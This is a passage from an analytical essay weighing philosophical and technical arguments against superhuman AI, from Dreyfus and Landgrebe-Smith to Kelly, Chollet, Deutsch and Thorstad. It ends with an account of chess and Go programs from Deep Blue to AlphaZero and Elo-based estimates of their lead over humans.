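When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, many AI researchers were trying to write down what people know as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus thought expert knowledge does not have that form. In his view, a beginner at chess or driving follows rules, but an expert takes in the whole situation and responds, much as a cyclist keeps her balance, and experts usually cannot state any rule that would reproduce their skill.

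Dreyfus also argued that rules cannot supply a sense of relevance. When a reading jumps during an experiment, a physicist suspects a loose contact and ignores the curtains. A program that works from a list of facts needs a rule that curtains don't matter, then an exception for days when sunlight warms the apparatus, then a way to recognise when the exception applies, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a place in a culture, so some things already matter to them before they start to reason.

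He has since proved largely right about written rules. Nobody managed to write down how to recognise a face in ordinary photographs, but neural networks, which are programs with many numbers adjusted by training on examples, learned to do it. What they learn resembles know-how, because their makers generally cannot state it as a rule either. Networks also learn which parts of an input affect the output.

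This success weakens Dreyfus's wider conclusion about computers. A computer running a network follows rules for adding and multiplying numbers, not rules about faces. His regress begins only when the rules have to describe the subject matter. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus himself accepted that the brain may be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as such networks do.

The part of the argument about bodies has held up better. Chalmers replies that engineers can build in whatever matters. They could put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or use more computing to simulate the surroundings together with the brain. That is a good answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but it does not show that a language model without a body can acquire an expert's sense of relevance from text. A sense of relevance learned from examples may also fail when nothing in the examples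 points to the problem. The rule for choosing experiments failed in roughly this way when it directed measurements away from an unsuspected peak.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith criticize Harris for predicting superintelligence without asking what intelligence is or how anyone could engineer it. They conclude that nobody will ever build a computer with the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit, let alone a person.

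Landgrebe and Smith start from the fact that every AI system is an algorithm, and therefore mathematics that a computer can execute. Such mathematics works well for what they call logic systems, such as the solar system or a toaster, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and physical laws. A brain is a complex system. Its parts change and combine in new ways, several forces act on it at once, and it constantly uses energy, so it never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour also depends on its surroundings and on differences in its starting state that are too small to measure. They argue that mathematics can capture only its repeating patterns, such as the cycle of sleep and waking. In their view, better brain scans wouldn't help, because trillions of biochemical events occur in the body every second and take a different course in each person.

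Much of this fairly explains why nobody can predict in detail what a brain will do next, but building an intelligent system doesn't require such prediction. Weather forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain in Leiden on a given afternoon three months from now, yet their models produce realistic storms. Similarly, a simulated physicist could diverge from the original within seconds and still be a good physicist. The differences between people even count against Landgrebe and Smith. If the biochemistry takes a different course in everyone, yet people are still intelligent, intelligence cannot depend on one exact course of events.

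They could answer that weather models rest on known equations and that nobody has such equations for the brain. This is a serious obstacle to emulation. Chalmers responds to a similar objection from another critic by allowing plenty of time. He expects people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings, and he admits these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

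A larger gap in the argument is that outthinking people may not require a model of the human mind. A machine could foresee a scientist's question without reproducing anything in her head. The computer scientist Igor Aleksander has argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a quite different route from human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reject artificial evolution because, they argue, nobody can recreate the environment in which intelligence evolved or the early humans who lived in it. But engineers could use any process that produces intelligence, so they would not have to repeat human evolution.

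Landgrebe and Smith also concede that machine translation works because its inventors found a logic system that approximates some outputs of human language closely enough to be useful. Proofs, designs and research questions are outputs too, so the dispute becomes how much of human intellectual output an algorithm can match or improve on, and the properties of complex systems don't settle that.

A machine may still need a model of people to choose which questions to pursue, because a question's worth depends partly on what people want to understand. Without one, it might keep proving theorems that interest no one. But people write at length about their interests, so a machine could learn about them from text, without a theory of neurons.

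### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They deny that anyone could create it by machine learning at a feasible cost, and they offer a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm A, within a given limit on program length, that satisfies

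Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) may be small and shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and an algorithm that succeeds 2% of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such an algorithm.

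van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs become astronomical as situations grow more complex. Like most such results, the proof relies on the standard assumption that certain notoriously hard problems have no fast solution. It starts from one of these problems, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the second item perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which, and an earlier proof had shown that it is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples several times and test the best result on fresh ones. A result better than chance would reveal that the perfect program exists. Her method would then solve an intractable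 problem quickly, so no such method exists.

From this they infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but behaves differently in rigorous ones. They conclude the same about single capacities such as language and reasoning. They argue that splitting up the work would not help, because putting the parts back together would also be intractable.

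Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in general terms. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the distributions these methods cannot learn. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

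Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train programs to recognise objects. One could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics, and the proof would then imply that learning to classify these pictures is intractable. Programs have done this successfully since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

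One possible repair is to show that human behaviour contains the hard cases. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, including ciphers designed to make their output unpredictable. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the intermediate steps, the procedure may be easy to learn, and that if the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn the result, so we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from the failure. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, because a method with the right bias can quickly learn what a blind search would never find.

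Children, for example, learn to behave like people within a couple of decades from limited and messy experience, presumably because they are born with suitable biases. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution needed an enormous search to find those biases, but their theorem doesn't show that engineers would need one too.

The theorem's standard is so low that existing systems can test it. We can treat the text so far as the situation and the writer's next word as the behaviour. A model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would be right about once in 100,000 attempts. Language models do far better than that on long passages they have never processed before. This doesn't refute the mathematics, because writing is only part of what people do and the theorem concerns growth without limit. But it is strong evidence against the inference that systems built by learning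 cannot do even slightly better than chance.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. The theorem would also matter less to the claim that AI will outthink people than to the claim that AI will resemble them, because a machine that proved theorems no human could prove would be better at mathematics even though it imitated humans poorly.

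### Judging intelligence by what a system does

John Searle, another philosopher, imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book for answering written questions in it. His answers convince Chinese speakers outside, though he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, and that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers can set this objection aside because he judges intelligence by behaviour, and a cure for a disease would work whether or not the machine that found it understood it.

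This reply works against critics who say that something inner would be missing, but not against Lucas, Dreyfus, or Landgrebe and Smith, who predict that the behaviour will fall short. Some critics make understanding part of the definition of intelligence. Chalmers replies that his argument still works if "intelligence" means understanding, since an emulated brain would give AI human-level understanding and better methods could extend it. That reply is weaker for today's systems, because it relies on his view that copying the brain's internal computational structure also copies the mind, and a language model does not copy that structure.

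A critic who accepts the behavioural measure can still raise a problem about creativity. For Landgrebe and Smith, an intelligent act suits a new situation, comes suddenly, doesn't depend on training or trial and error, and is new to whoever performs it. The last two conditions concern how the act came about, which we can't tell from the output alone. A question that seems original to a physicist may paraphrase something in one of the millions of documents a model was trained on. So the critic can fairly ask for evidence about what the system had already been given.

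The critic cannot fairly disqualify a system just because it was trained. Kamerlingh Onnes had worked on low temperatures for many years before he chose mercury, and only that step was new. A trained machine can meet the same standard. If the critic insists that nothing a trained machine produces could count as creative, she is making a point about the meaning of "creative", and the machine might still produce better questions than we do.

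Her stronger reply is that understanding may be one of the causes of creative behaviour. A system without it might do well on familiar kinds of problem but fail when progress requires asking a question that nobody has asked. People can test this, because the failure would show in what the system does.

### What each argument would forbid

If these arguments were sound, they would rule out very different things.

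| Argument | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | A computer program that matches human mathematical insight in every respect | Machine proofs of famous open problems |
| Dreyfus on rules | Expert skill that comes from written rules | Skill that a network learns from examples |
| Dreyfus on the body | An expert's sense of relevance in a system with no body or culture | The same ability in a robot that lives among others |
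| Landgrebe and Smith | Any appropriate act by a machine in a situation that is really new to it | Useful results that approximate part of what people produce |
| van Rooij and colleagues | A feasible way to learn human-like behaviour in complex situations, even slightly better than chance | Superhuman work by methods unlike human thought |

New results are least likely to refute Lucas and Penrose, because a machine could settle every open problem on a mathematician's list without contradicting them. For the same reason, their argument gives little assurance that people will stay ahead of machines. Landgrebe and Smith are the most open to refutation, because a single clear case of a machine finding a good approach to a new problem, without having trained on anything similar, would be enough. If Dreyfus was right about the body, systems that learn only from text should keep failing to notice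 what matters, even as they get better at solving the problems people give them.

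## The case that there is no single scale and little room above us

Someone can accept that machines think and still doubt that they will outthink people. Such a person might reject premise 2, arguing that minds differ in too many ways to be ranked, or premise 3, arguing that the best humans are already close to the limit of what thinking can achieve.

### Kelly on the many dimensions of intelligence

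Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made five objections to superhuman AI on his blog, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
3. Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
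5. Progress requires other things besides intelligence.

To support the first objection, Kelly lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody can rank them by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of animal thinking but no single overall measure. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it does badly at most other mental tasks. Kelly expects AI systems to be similarly uneven. He thinks they will be useful mainly because they think differently from us, and he compares them to aliens.

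But the claim that AI will outthink people can do without a single scale. Let a_1, …, a_k be a machine's levels of ability at k kinds of intellectual work, and let b_1, …, b_k be the levels of the best human at each kind. The machine outthinks people if

a_i > b_i for every i from 1 to k.

This comparison leaves many pairs of minds unranked. Neither a person nor a squirrel comes out ahead if the list of abilities includes remembering where acorns are buried, but the person does if it includes only the abilities that physics requires. Kelly can hardly object to comparing minds one ability at a time, since he does so when he says that squirrels remember places better than people do.

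His objection is still a good reason to expect that outthinking people will be difficult. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating the best human at each kind of work, and success at one kind doesn't affect its chances at the others. If there are ten kinds, its chance of winning at all of them is only about 35%. If there are twenty, it is about 12%. The chances are better if the abilities tend to rise together.

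Kelly's second objection is that engineers cannot make everything about a design as good as possible at once, so he expects a mind that does everything to do nothing as well as a specialist. He points out that machines surpass us at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

However, a designer has to trade one quality for another only after making the best possible use of fixed resources. Until then, several qualities can improve together. Cars, for example, are now faster, safer and more economical than in 1920. A general system also only has to beat human specialists, who face trade-offs of their own, rather than specialised machines, and it can run a specialised program when a task needs one.

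Even the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on general intelligence. Chalmers restates it using G, an ability that people know how to raise, and H, an ability that they care about. He assumes that a system's ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion to its own G. If people can build a system with more G than they have, and H keeps rising with G, then both explode unless something interrupts the process.

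The dispute with Kelly then becomes an empirical question about which abilities rise together. Many mental abilities do in people, but Chalmers warns that the pattern may not hold in machines. He thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to extend to doing science than to being happy, and he suggests that a measure of intelligence might track calculation well and wisdom less well. Kelly's doubt is therefore strongest for choosing research problems, which may depend on wisdom at least as much as on calculation.

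### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

*The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), by François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues that nobody can keep raising intelligence by improving a brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a particular set of problems. Chollet writes that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild do not develop ordinary human intelligence. The fullest answer is *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. It quotes the essay at length and responds point by point.

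Chollet relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. MIRI answers with a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for this coin and terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession starts from ignorance and learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

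(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 73 heads and 27 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about 72.5%, and after 7 heads and 93 tails, about 7.8%. It is therefore nearly as good as the specialised rule on the first coin and far better on the second. But if a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. In this sense a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and the theorem does not prevent a machine from being more general than a person. The theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds unlike ours where the past is no guide to the future. Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he does think minds can be compared.

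Chollet also argued that if brains were what limited problem-solving, people with extremely high IQs would solve the major outstanding problems, and they don't. MIRI replies with Yudkowsky's point that people differ very little from one another, and supports it with genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten inherited parts, and half the population had each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex mental machinery must therefore be much the same in everyone, von Neumann included. This is a good answer to Chollet, but it only removes a piece of evidence against premise 3 and doesn't show how much room there is above von Neumann.

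Chollet is more persuasive about tools. No individual could build an AI from nothing, but civilisation can because it has books, mathematics, computers and the work of countless people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. If most human achievement comes from techne, a better brain might add little to it.

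In reply, MIRI cites a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. People combine their thinking inefficiently because they have to put it into words, while the parts of a machine could exchange information much faster. One game is weak evidence about civilisation as a whole. A simpler reply is that a machine can use our books and computers too, so techne gives people no exclusive advantage.

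A mind's surroundings still limit how fast it can make discoveries. In his fifth objection, Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. A superintelligence in Leiden would have needed liquid helium as much as Kamerlingh Onnes did. But its human rivals would have been waiting for the same experiments, and it could have outthought them by choosing better ones. Kelly is right that progress would be slower than thinkism implies, but a superintelligence could still outthink people.

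### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nothing explicable is beyond human understanding. He starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An old laptop can therefore eventually do whatever a supercomputer does. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because we can create and understand any explanation that anyone could.

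Deutsch accepts that people could build a machine that thinks, but he denies that it could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. In his view, we can explain things and chimpanzees cannot, and there is no further step of that kind to take. If a superintelligence's explanation were only too long or intricate for us, we could extend our memory and speed with notebooks and computers. If anything else kept us from understanding it, there would be a part of the world that humans could never explain, and Deutsch regards belief in such a thing as no better than belief in the supernatural.

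The universality of computers is a mathematical result about idealised machines, whereas the universality of explainers is a conjecture. With enough time and paper, the man in Searle's closed room could carry out every step of a superintelligent program without understanding what it was doing. So the ability to carry out any computation does not guarantee the ability to understand everything that can be understood. Deutsch could answer that the man can ask why each step works and gradually build up an understanding, as mathematicians do with a long proof. Nobody has shown that this always succeeds or produced an explanation for which it must fail.

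MIRI gives an example that partly supports him. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relationship between temperature and pressure that nobody yet knew. MIRI believes the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is similar but much larger. The two gaps seem to differ in kind, though, since a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to the person from 1517 but never to the chimpanzee. The example can't settle whether anything could be to us what we are to the chimpanzee, which is the point in dispute.

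Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory may decide who reaches an explanation first. In his third objection, Kelly notes that the universality of computers assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. He was criticising the hope of reproducing human minds in silicon, but the point applies equally to Deutsch. Suppose that finding some explanation takes a trillion attempts, and that a scientist makes one attempt a second for 2,000 hours a year. She could find it in principle, but she would need almost 140,000 years, while a machine making a million attempts a second would need twelve days.

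The scientist could use the machine herself, and Deutsch would count this as extending her own reach, but the machine would still be the one to find the explanation. She could then study it for as long as she liked, so his view offers hope that people would come to understand what machines discover. It doesn't imply that people would discover it first or that they could keep up with the machines.

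### How chance can cap a score

Kelly's fourth objection is that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit, and he asks what evidence there is that we are not already at it. Sotala's reply to other general limits applies here too, since a limit need not be anywhere near us. Chalmers considers a more careful version in which people are at a local maximum, meaning that more intelligent systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. He thinks this has little initial plausibility. If it were true, it would mainly hinder attempts to improve human brains or emulations of them, and would hinder systems with quite different designs much less.

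A limit near the human level is much more plausible for tasks where luck decides part of the result. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than to a separate species. They think chess, where programs have far surpassed people, is a poor guide to most real tasks. Many tasks have irreducible error, which no amount of reasoning can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people are already close to the limit in some of these tasks.

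The coin that lands heads 73% of the time shows how such a limit works. Before each flip, forecasters give a probability of heads. Afterwards each pays a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her forecast and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. If the true probability is p and she forecasts q, her average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can reduce the second term to zero by forecasting better, but she can't change the first, which for this coin is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971.

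| Forecaster | Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the coin | 50% | 0.2500 |
| Has watched a few flips | 65% | 0.2035 |
| Has trained for years | 70% | 0.1980 |
| Reasons perfectly | 73% | 0.1971 |

The trained forecaster's penalty is less than half a percent above a perfect forecaster's. A machine of unlimited intelligence could beat her only by that much, and it would take a huge number of flips to tell them apart.

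A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes two predictions they made about tasks they think are like this. They predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

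These predictions rule out less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully", so a small but reliable lead would not clearly refute them. The forecasting prediction would still hold if a system beat every individual forecaster but only matched good teams, although that system would have outthought people at forecasting if the standard is the best individual. The persuasion prediction would still hold if a system changed opinions better than any human could, unless it got people to act against their own interests.

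The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* already calls the predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor address readers who adopted their view because GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, disappointed them. They argue that one product release is a poor reason to change one's mind about where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one impressive forecasting result should not convert many people to the opposite view.

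The idea of irreducible error has a deeper problem, because what is chance to one forecaster may be predictable to another. Suppose the coin is really two coins. Three times out of four, the person flipping uses one that lands heads 91% of the time, and otherwise uses one that lands heads 19% of the time. Heads still come up 73% of the time overall, so a forecaster who can't tell the coins apart will conclude that the average penalty can't go below 0.1971. A forecaster who can tell them apart will forecast 91% or 19%, depending on the coin, and her average penalty will be about 0.10, roughly half as much.

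Each election happens only once, so nobody can observe its true probability. If the best human teams stop improving, they may have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or they may be failing to distinguish elections that have different probabilities. The claim that people are near the limit is therefore hard to test except by seeing whether a better forecaster appears.

Chance also matters much less in some kinds of intellectual work than in others. Luck may help a mathematician find a proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, so no limit like the 0.1971 applies to how many theorems a machine can prove. Choosing research problems falls in between. Kamerlingh Onnes had good reasons to choose mercury, but he could not have known that its resistance would vanish. To the extent that success in choosing problems depends on luck, a machine could improve on people only by trying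 more problems.

### Thorstad on the rising cost of progress

Intelligence far above the human level may be possible but impractical to reach. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the prediction that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes how fast the growth that is supposed to follow would be and how long it would last.

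Ordinary exponential growth would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. As Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) points out on its blog, a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, and nobody would call that an explosion of wealth. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Predictions of an explosion therefore usually involve a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

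Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, because periods of rapid growth often end. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the actual figure for that year is a little over 8 billion.

His main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers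 with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find, since the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

Thorstad adds three further obstacles:

- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits end many periods of growth. Some transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove.
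- Performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought at best steady, linear gains.

Most published answers accept that ideas get harder to find. They ask whether the supply of research could grow even faster than the difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, uses a model in which the growth rate of AI technology is

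g = δ R^λ / A^β.

A is the level of the technology, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. A positive β means each improvement requires more research than the last. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β) and keeps rising if λ/β is greater than 1. An explosion can therefore happen even if each improvement is harder than the last.

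The speed of AI progress can depend heavily on the supply of research. Suppose AI technology takes a year to double, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If every doubling also doubles monthly research, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and ten doublings take less than four years. If monthly research stays the same, ten doublings take about 113 years.

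Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Data on returns to research in frontier AI are scarce, so Shah and colleagues rely on a study of software research in general, which found that returns may be high enough for an explosion, but not conclusively. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but argues that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that poor returns to research would not be enough to rule out explosive economic growth.

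Computing power could still be the bottleneck, because researchers need it to run experiments and adding more researchers may not make up for a shortage. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if researchers are a poor enough substitute for computing power, software improvements alone produce an explosion only if past improvements make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. That condition is very demanding, and human researchers have not set off an explosion so far. In the 2026 model, the tasks that only people can do are another bottleneck. The growth of research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the rate at which AI takes over those tasks.

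### Passing the best humans without an explosion

These obstacles are strong objections to an intelligence explosion but much weaker objections to a machine that merely passes the best humans. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In the example with a constant amount of research, the first two doublings take only two and a half years. If the best humans were two doublings away, machines would pass them soon, though no explosion would ever follow. The halving gains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) can at most double a machine's intelligence, but doubling would take a machine from just below the best human to well above that level.

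Bottlenecks could likewise prevent an explosion but still allow a large speedup, such as a process running ten times faster. MIRI guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, delays elsewhere might limit the speedup in progress to a factor of 50. No data supports this guess, but even a far smaller gain might be enough to overtake people.

Thorstad's evidence from chess even favours premise 3, because programs passed every human player through steady rather than explosive improvement. Whether that improvement counts as linear also depends on the measure. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers points out that an argument for an explosion may succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another that merely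 rescales it. Rescaling doesn't change who is ahead, so it doesn't affect the claim that AI will outthink people.

If physics becomes harder, progress slows for physicists as well as for AI. Diminishing returns would keep people ahead only if each gain became so expensive that developers gave up before AI reached the level of the best humans. Estimating that risk requires knowing how far away that level is and how steeply the cost rises on the way. Chess ratings supply both figures, but there is no accepted rating for choosing research problems, so nobody can yet make the estimate for that skill.

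## What superhuman play in games shows

Board games provide the oldest evidence for premise 5, that success in narrow tasks carries over to open-ended thought. Programs have beaten the best humans at these games for decades. Over that time, programmers built less and less human knowledge into the programs, so games are also the clearest case of machines going beyond what people could teach them.

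### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep Blue as a combination of special hardware, a search through possible moves, and rules written by human experts for judging positions.

To judge a position, such a program adds up features that chess masters consider important, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the pattern of the pawns. If x_i measures a feature and w_i is its weight, the score is

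v = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design in Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, and notes that Deep Blue's was very similar.

The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White can capture a pawn or retreat a bishop. After the capture, Black's replies lead to scores of +3 or −5, and after the retreat, to +1 or 0. Black will pick the reply with the lower score, so the capture is worth −5 to White and the retreat is worth 0, and the program retreats. If it examined the retreat first, it can drop the capture as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, since Black's other replies can't make the capture better for White. Shortcuts like this let the program look much further ahead.

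This approach failed in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found good rules for judging positions, so programs had to learn to judge them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned partly by imitation. One neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo used both networks to focus its search on the moves they rated highly.

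AlphaGo Zero (2017) did without the human games and learned Go from self-play alone. AlphaZero, which followed within months, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules and a network that at first played at random. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The network receives a position and returns p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
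2. A search plays out many continuations. It favours moves with a high probability, good forecasts further down the line, and few visits so far. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to π, until the rules determine the result, z.
4. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce

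l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its first guess about the moves differed from the search's output, and the third keeps the network's internal numbers small. Searching generally produces better moves than the network's first guess. Learning to reproduce the search's choices improves that guess, which gives the next search a better starting point. The program can therefore keep improving even when nobody is good enough to teach it.

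AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from making better choices about which positions to examine. It also beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

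During training, AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the openings that human chess players use most, without being shown them. People had taken centuries to develop these ideas, and AlphaZero then went further. In a limited sense, this is the foresight that believers in premise 5 expect from AI. But AlphaZero's makers had given it the problem of how to win at chess.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each player was narrow. The psychologist Gary Marcus has disputed the claim that AlphaZero started from a blank slate. Canaan and colleagues report that he pointed out that people had supplied the rules and the idea of searching a tree of moves, and that the system could not handle a variation of the game without more training.

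### How large the lead is in chess

Elo ratings let one estimate how far ahead the best programs are. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Shah and colleagues compare the 3643 rating of the best chess program of 2024 with the highest rating any human had reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The 761-point difference gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8%. A draw counts as half a win, so this could mean 976 wins and 24 draws in 1,000 games.

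The calculation is flawed because the two ratings come from separate lists. The program earned its rating against other programs, and Carlsen earned his against people. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs. The results of those games therefore can't determine how the programs' list lines up with the human one. If the programs' list runs 200 points too high, the program's expected score against Carlsen falls to about 96%. The list would have to be 761 points too high for Carlsen to be an equal match, which nobody seriously proposes. The 98.8% figure is therefore rough, but the program is still the stronger player.

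Elo ratings also assume that strength lies on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Experiments with a Go program later produced a striking counterexample.

### Move 37

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although players usually chose the third or fourth. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

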